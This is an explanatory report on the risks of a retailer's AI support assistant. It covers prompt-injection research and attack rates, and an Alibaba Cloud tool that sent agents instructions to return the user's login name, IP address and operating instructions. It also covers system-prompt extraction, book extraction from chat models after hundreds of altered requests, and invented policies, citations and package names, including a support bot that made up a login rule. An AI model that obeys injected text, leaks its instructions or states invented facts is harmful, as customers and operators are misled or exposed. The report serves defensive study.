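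The team's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by the trick they use and gives the attacking model an extra reward for finding a new trick. It also trains the defending model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After training, Qwen completed 65.0% of clean tasks, and ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could rewrite an injection about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

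### What system cards report

Anthropic publishes the success rates of prompt injection attacks in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much the rate depends on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

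If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that every attempt failed in some cases while others needed only a few attempts. The average for single attempts hides this difference. Even if the attempts were independent, the perfect coding score, zero successes in 200 attempts, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

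Newer models are more resistant to indirect injections. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of these attacks. The retailer should still test its own assistant, because the assistant's functions and emails differ from those in any provider's benchmark. The test should allow the attacker many attempts.

### Injections on the live web

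Khodayari and colleagues also measured how common injections are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

About 70% of these were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers and comments, and site owners had written most of them. A typical example tells an AI visitor to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data. Others forbid reuse of personal information or are meant to expose bots. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, for instance by demanding a positive review.

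Only 13 of the injections tried to steal data, and 157 tried to make a system run harmful commands. Customer-support assistants were among the main targets of both kinds. These attacks matter more than their small share of the total suggests, because support assistants often have access to customer records and payment functions.

Google reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 study of the same archive. It found pranks, advertising, attempts to deter bots and a few malicious injections, most of them unsophisticated. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the rise could be a small number of pages. The security company Forcepoint reported live injections that same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

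Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss many injections with unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues' method could also miss injections in other languages. Both also covered only public pages, so they would miss an injection that someone emailed to the retailer to get a refund. The counts show that people write injections outside laboratories, but the retailer can't use them to estimate how many will reach its inbox.

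### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to AI agents

Established companies write such text too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer's report, from December 2026, that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions aimed at AI agents. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary requests for information such as billing data began to fail. Some of the replies contained English instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which the developer's requests needed.

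Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered the replies, which were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would no longer send such countermeasures as prompts. The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

Some details remain unclear. The developer ran the technical checks from one computer, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behavior. The company blamed frequent requests, but the developer also received the text after a single request that contained the tool's identifying string.

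The replies came over a connection with a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A certificate confirms who sent a message, not that the message is safe to obey. If the retailer's assistant checks deliveries through a courier's server, it should treat the courier's replies as information about parcels and never as instructions, even if the courier is reputable.

### Why the system prompt must not hold secrets

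Alibaba Cloud's text contained a request for the agents' operating instructions, and a customer can ask the retailer's assistant for the same thing. The system prompt is in the context, so the model can repeat it. The operator can tell the model to keep it confidential, but that instruction is also text, and an attacker can try to override it. According to The Record, attackers used prompt injection to obtain the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine.

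A filter that blocks exact copies of the system prompt would not reliably prevent leaks, because the model could translate the prompt, paraphrase it or reveal it a sentence at a time. Anything else in the context can leak in the same ways. Passwords and access keys therefore belong in the application's code. When the model asks for an order lookup, the code can use the database password without showing it to the model. The code should also fetch only the current customer's records, so that the model has no other customer's data to reveal.

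Customers can even learn some rules without seeing the prompt. If the assistant says whether a refund would need approval, a customer can find the limit by asking about different amounts and narrowing the range each time. Ten answers are enough to find any whole-dollar limit up to $1,024. The retailer should assume that customers know the $200 limit and enforce it in the refund code, where knowing the number doesn't help anyone get past it.

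## Training data that reappears in answers

Besides repeating text from its context, a model can reproduce text it stored in its weights during training, such as a page of a novel. Researchers call this storage memorization, and they use the term extraction for getting the model to output the stored text. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs, and explains that some memorized text never comes out. The retailer can't change what its provider's model memorized, but it can check what the assistant sends to customers.

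### The 50-token test

The standard test uses 100 consecutive tokens from a document in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 and counts the passage as extracted if the model produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words.

A test that asked for fewer tokens would count more lucky guesses as memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended, which the model could not have memorized. When the test asked for only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which were false alarms. Predictable wording could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions.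 With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the newer ones.

The chance that a model produces a particular passage is the product of its chances at each token:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the passage, $y_{<t}$ is the part before it and $\ell$ is the length. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, a 50-token passage comes out 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token it comes out 0.5% of the time, and at 0.3 about seven times in $10^{27}$.

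A passage can therefore be far more likely than chance and still never appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage in the newer book, excluding that book's quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorized passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. The 12.3% is closer to an operator's practical risk, though the 68.5% could matter to a court that treats the model itself as a copy.

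### Whole books from four production models

The 50-token test works poorly on chat models, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a longer procedure on four models on sale in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of which were under copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily.

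In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue. A response passed if it contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the text that came next. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after repeated, altered requests. In the second phase, the researchers kept asking for more until the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit on requests. They supplied no more of the book's text, so any further matching passages came from the model.

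They then compared the output with the book by finding runs of identical words in the same order. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and dropped any result shorter than 20 words. Next, they joined runs separated by no more than ten words and dropped anything shorter than 100. The score is near-verbatim recall:

$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words in the remaining runs and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. The score is conservative. An isolated 90-word copy counts for nothing, and passages that come out in the wrong order may not count either.

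The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered requests before the model complied | Near-verbatim recall | Longest run, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

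Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The first phase failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, and for a control novel published after their training data ended. Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

Ahmed and colleagues warned against using the scores in this table to compare models. They chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more of the books when the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its low score is therefore partly due to its refusals, and it may have memorized much more.

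Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to all four providers on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though the researchers do not attribute this to their findings. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now more than a year old, so the retailer can't assume that the percentages apply to a newer one.

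### Copying that nobody asked for

A kettle retailer is more likely to encounter copied text in the answer to an ordinary question than a customer who makes hundreds of requests to extract a novel. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a tutorial. Because the training data was private, the researchers searched 10 terabytes of public web text for matches to the models' answers.

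Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text belonged to a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Much of this overlap was harmless. Many of the strings were stock phrases, and 50 characters are only about 13 to 17 tokens, which is short enough for predictable wording to produce matches. In news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high when the models wrote about events in their training data as when they wrote about later ones. Since the models can't have memorized reports of the later events, predictable wording may account for about half of the overlap in news articles.

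Long matches are better evidence of copying, but they were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, which would be 25,000 of the retailer's million daily answers. Only 0.01% contained a match of at least 1,000 characters, which would be 100 answers a day. The retailer's true numbers are probably different, because support answers are often short and cover a narrower range of subjects. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and code was especially prone to long matches. One model reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

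People writing for the same purposes usually copied less than language models did. The typical human text had no 50-character match. Film reviews were an exception, on average, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 human reviews that consisted almost entirely of matching text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site.

An operator can ask for originality in the system prompt. Aerni and colleagues found that this cut the average overlap for the Llama models from about 16% to 6%, and for the GPT and Claude models by at least three percentage points. The instruction is worth including, but it doesn't replace checking the output, because the models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

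Some matches come from text in the prompt rather than from memorization. The retailer's assistant should repeat the return policy word for word, which it can do because the search step put the policy in the prompt. A check for copied training text therefore has to ignore matches to text in the prompt.

### Personal data and the operator's own training text

Copied personal data can do harm at much shorter lengths than copied prose. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which researchers got GPT-2 to output identifying information about people in its training data. A name and phone number may be fewer than 20 tokens long, so neither the 50-token test nor a filter that looks for matches of that length would detect them. A short match can still be strong evidence of copying, because a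 phone number is less predictable than a stock phrase, and a model guessing ten digits at random would be right once in ten billion tries.

If personal data appears in an answer, the retailer first needs to find out where it came from. If another customer's address was in the context, the fault is in the code that fetched the records. If it wasn't, the model may have memorized the address or made up one that looks real.

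An operator that fine-tunes a model, meaning that it continues the training on its own examples, becomes responsible for what the model memorizes from them. If the retailer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 old support chats, the model could give one customer's details to another. The most direct protection is to remove names, addresses and order numbers from the chats beforehand. The retailer should also remove duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorize text that appears several times, though Ippolito and colleagues warn that a model can memorize text it has seen only once.

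The retailer can test its fine-tuned model more reliably than an outsider can test a provider's, because it knows which chats it trained on. It could hold back 2,000 similar chats from training, then prompt the model with the beginning of each of these and of 2,000 training chats. Suppose the model reproduced the next 50 tokens of 60 training chats (3%) and 4 held-back chats (0.2%). The 4 matches would probably be sentences that support staff pasted into many chats. The difference of 2.8 percentage points would suggest that the model had memorized passages from at least 1,400 of the 50,000 training chats, and other prompts might reveal more.

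Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from the provider's original training data. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its safety training and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claims that fine-tuned models can reproduce most of some books. Cooper, who also worked on the Ahmed study, objects that the paper's main measure counts matches of only five words and that its prompts may give away some of the text. The weaker claim, that fine-tuning can expose earlier training data, has better support. An operator that fine-tunes a model should test it again for copying, even if the provider tested the original.

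### Filters that look for copied text

A recitation filter compares a model's output with an index of known text and blocks matches. Some providers run these filters themselves, so the application's operator may not expect a block. Aerni and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned a recitation error and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. Ahmed and colleagues received empty responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a link to an explanation. The application needs to handle these cases along with other refusals and cut-off answers.

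Searching terabytes of text for every answer would be slow, so a filter can use a Bloom filter, a compact index that starts as a long row of zeros. To add a passage, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts the passage into a position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a passage, it calculates the positions again. If any of the bits is 0, the passage is not in the index. If they are all 1, the passage is probably there, but other passages may have set the same bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact copy of a stored passage, but it produces some false hits. The false-hit rate is approximately

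$$f = \left(1 - e^{-k/b}\right)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of hash functions and $b$ is the number of bits per stored passage. Seven functions and ten bits give a rate of 0.8%.

Ippolito and colleagues built such an index for an 800-gigabyte collection of text. It took 40.5 gigabytes when they stored every ten-token sequence, and 1.6 gigabytes when they stored only those that occurred more than once. Their system checks each token before adding it to the answer and chooses another if the token would complete a stored sequence. A false hit changes only one token in this system, but does more harm in a filter that blocks the whole answer.

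A false-hit rate of 0.8% sounds low, but each answer requires many lookups. A 500-token answer contains $500 - 50 + 1 = 451$ overlapping windows of 50 tokens. If the lookups are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{451} \approx 97.3\%$$

If all the retailer's answers were this long, the filter would wrongly block about 973,000 of its million answers a day. It is reasonable to treat the windows as independent here, because hash functions send even very similar windows to unrelated positions. The main exception is repeated text. A stock sentence gives the same result every time, so a single false match in it could block thousands of answers.

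With more hash functions and a larger index, using about 22 bits per passage instead of ten, the retailer could reduce the chance of a false hit to 1% per answer. That would still block 10,000 good answers a day, so the retailer needs a second check that compares each hit with the original text before blocking anything. Even with the smaller index, the second check would handle only about 3.6 false hits per answer, or 42 a second across the service.

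A second check doesn't help with copies that differ slightly from the original, because the index never flags them. If a model copies 500 tokens but changes every fiftieth one, each of the 451 50-token windows contains a change. The filter finds nothing, although 98% of the text is the same. Shorter windows would catch more of these copies, but would also flag common phrases more often.

When Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact copies of training data, the models produced close variants without being told to, with spelling mistakes, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code, but it let through a well-known function with French variable names. When the researchers counted close variants as well as exact copies, they measured up to twice as much memorization. They cautioned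 that their similarity score might not match a person's judgment, so a filter that relied on it could block original text.

An application's operator usually can't build an index of everything the model might copy, because the provider's training data is private. The retailer can index its own fine-tuning chats, but a filter that blocks text copied from them can also reveal what they contain. If the assistant refuses to repeat one address but repeats others, a customer can infer that the first was in the chats. Removing the addresses before training avoids this.

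### What courts have decided

Courts disagree on whether memorization infringes copyright. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought over nine German songs. The court found that both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that simple questions, such as asking for a song's refrain, were enough to get the lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages, and OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision covered only a limited set of lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final.

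The Munich Regional Court took the same view of memorization in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores an approximation of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A British court had reached a different conclusion on the same question in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI. The Munich ruling also prohibits outputs that closely imitate six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. A filter that catches only exact copies would not satisfy such an order.

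In the United States, the main question has been whether training is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a license. Two federal judges in California ruled on this in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of the plaintiffs' books, so neither decision establishes that showing a customer several copied pages is lawful.

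On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to address AI training and fair use. It upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to develop a search tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling's relevance to chatbots is uncertain.

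A New York case against OpenAI could address generated text more directly. In late October 2026, the judge was considering requests to decide parts of it without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the rights holders, argues that training does not give the works a new purpose and harms a real market for licenses. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that training does give them a new purpose, and that the court should judge this by the model's outputs under realistic conditions. If the judge agrees with Sag, a law professor, overlap in everyday answers would matter more than a book that a model began to reproduce only after thousands of altered requests. The lyrics in the Munich case would be harder to dismiss as unrealistic, because anyone might ask a chatbot for the words of a song.

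All the defendants in these cases developed the AI systems in dispute. The retailer only passes a provider's output on to its customers, and none of the rulings settles whether it would share liability if its assistant sent someone a copied page.

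## False statements made in the operator's name

An assistant can also state something that appears in neither its context nor its training data. For example, the retailer's assistant might promise free courier collection, which the retailer has never offered. Researchers call a plausible, confidently worded falsehood a hallucination. Hallucination is one form of the misinformation that ranked near the top of OWASP's incident record.

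### How a model produces a claim with no source

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A date usually follows the words "was born on", so the model learns to give dates a high probability there, whether or not it has stored the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

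They also proved that pretraining pushes models toward such errors even if the training text contains none. The proof uses the model as a classifier. It takes a mixture of statements, half valid and half false, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

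where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For an unknown birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model does no better than a coin flip at recognizing the right date, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5 and the error rate is at least 99%, minus $\delta$.

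Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Later training that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" can make it large again, so the bound doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished product.

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the fact appears many times in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The retailer's return policy may appear once or not at all, while the policies of other shops appear thousands of times. Without the policy document in its context, the assistant is likely to give a return period typical of other shops.

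### Why scoring can reward a guess

Training after pretraining is supposed to reduce these errors, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

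Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only above 75% confidence.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested how a simple safeguard fares under ordinary scoring. Each model answered 4,326 obscure factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores, one of which is right answers minus wrong answers.

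| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. The retailer shouldn't expect similar error rates on return policies, because the models are about a year old or more and the questions were chosen to be hard.

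It is less certain that scoring causes models to invent things. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some from before the later stages of training and some from after. The later stages raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate in the trained versions but not in the original pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase from training would be concentrated on the questions where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it was not. The models may have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they didn't have. Either way, an operator that tells its assistant to cite documents should use ordinary code to confirm that each cited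 document exists.

Some theorists think no amount of training can eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI, where most of the Kalai team worked, replies that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible because the proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". For the retailer, "I don't know" is far less harmful than a false promise.

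### Three causes and their fixes

Suppose the retailer allows 30 days to return unwanted goods and 90 days to return goods that arrive damaged. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked six weeks ago asks for a refund, and the assistant says it is too late.

The search step may have returned the 30-day rule but not the 90-day one. If so, the retailer needs to fix the search, for instance by keeping both rules in the same passage. It can test the fix without calling the model, using a list of questions and the passages the search should return for each.

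If both rules were in the context, the model misread them. Better search won't fix that, but a stronger model, a shorter context or a clearer document might. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though those tools search a database of cases before answering.

Sometimes no document answers the customer's question. If a retailer has never decided who pays the postage on a return from abroad, for example, no search can find the answer. Someone has to write the policy, and until then the assistant should pass the question to a person. Instructions to abstain can make a model too cautious, though. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling two older OpenAI models to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated false answers, but the models also declined 10% of the questions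 they could have answered.

An engineer can tell these causes apart by adding the correct passage to the context by hand and running the request several times. If the answers become right, the search failed to retrieve the passage. If they stay wrong, the model is misreading it. If nobody can find a correct passage to add, the document is missing.

In April 2025, some customers of the coding company Cursor emailed support because they were being logged out when they switched devices. An AI bot that signed its emails "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the bot as saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers said they were canceling their subscriptions as the story spread, and that a cofounder apologized on Reddit and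 said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. The bot had no document explaining the bug because the company hadn't yet worked out what was wrong.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page on the same website that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

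Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced the relevant ones.

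The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss. On negligence, the tribunal asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

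Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to the retailer's assistant. Linking to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada from liability, and it probably wouldn't protect the retailer.

### Later rulings

In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm also held a medical practice liable for false claims by the chatbot on its website, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026). The court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

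In May 2026, the Munich Regional Court, which also decided the GEMA cases, held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are Google's own content and not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). The court granted an interim injunction because an overview had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). PPC Land reports that none of the linked pages supported the claims. Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW, writes that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

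A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot that invented a university campus, insisted the campus existed and promised to compensate the user if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim because an AI system cannot make a binding promise and the developer had not authorized the promise. According to Gowling WLG, the January 2026 judgment is final, and Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

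The retailer would have more trouble using that defense, because its assistant speaks only about the retailer's own goods and the retailer has authorized it to issue refunds. Fault mattered in the Air Canada case too, so records of testing and prompt corrections might help the retailer show that it took reasonable care.

False statements about people can also be defamatory. In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether Google is liable. American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses how Starbuck hopes to prove this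 about a statement that software generated.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich decision and argue that companies should be held responsible for what their AI tells people. This seems sensible, because an operator can decide where to use an assistant and how to check it, while a customer usually sees only the answer.

### Invented package names

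Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding assistant sometimes tells them to install a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the invented name, which requires only an email address, and uploads malicious code under it. The installation, which would otherwise fail with an error, then succeeds without warning.

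Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models available in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist, depending on the model. The one open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. If the retailer's programmers asked for code 2,000 times a day, 43 to 68 of the answers would contain an invented name. The models had no tools for looking names up, so an assistant with access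 to the registry might do better.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several providers with a single registration. Few attackers seem to have tried this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it.

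Churilov's main rates leave out packages that existed when the model named them, even if they were traps. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names hallucinated by small models running on a programmer's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes, so checking that a package exists is not enough. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is still writing, but this too depends on a trustworthy list of names. The retailer's safest option is to let its programmers install only approved packages, though this will cause some delay when they need a new one.

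### How a grounding check works

Customer-service answers have no registry to check against, but a grounding check can compare them with policy documents before the customer receives them. For example, it might check the answer "Because your kettle arrived damaged, you have 90 days to return it, and a courier will collect it for free."

1. Software, often a second language model, splits the answer into separate claims: damaged goods have a 90-day return period, and a courier will collect the kettle for free.
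2. A search finds the closest passage for each claim. The first matches the rule on damaged goods. The best match for the second is a passage about collecting large appliances.
3. A model scores how well each passage supports its claim. The first claim gets a high score and the second a low one, because a kettle isn't a large appliance.
4. The application acts on the scores. It can send the answer, have the model rewrite it without the courier, or block it and pass the customer to a person.

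*GSAR* (2026) refines this design by subtracting points when a source contradicts a claim, because that is worse than the source not mentioning the claim. The paper describes a protocol for testing the design but doesn't carry out the test, and its small calibration exercise used a language model as the grader. The design is a useful template, but the retailer can't infer from the paper how many false promises a check would catch.

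The retailer can use its own answers to measure the check's sensitivity, the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity, the share of true claims it passes. Staff can create false claims by altering true ones. With 400 false claims, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Specificity has to be very high, because one false alarm can hold up a whole answer. If the check passes 98% of true claims and each answer contains five, it will flag about 10% of entirely correct answers, assuming the errors are independent.

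Even a perfect grounding check only confirms that an answer agrees with a document. If the retailer shortens the period for damaged goods to 60 days but leaves the old policy in the search index, the false answer "you have 90 days" will pass. A false claim can also pass if two official sources disagree, as Air Canada's chatbot and web page did, because it may match the wrong one. The retailer should give each policy an effective date, remove old versions from the index and keep each rule in only one place.

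A claim can also be true in general but wrong for the customer. "You have 30 days to return an item" matches the rule on unwanted goods, but it would mislead someone with a damaged kettle. To catch this, the check has to cover the customer's question as well as the answer.

### Three ways to answer a refund question

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by giving the model less to write. For the customer whose kettle arrived cracked six weeks ago, it has three options:

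| Design | What the model decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Which rule applies, what follows from it and how to word the reply | Any of these |
| Quoted policy | Which passage to show | The passage is outdated or covers a different case |
| Fixed answer from code | Whether the customer is reporting damage | The model misclassifies the message, or the code contains the wrong rule |

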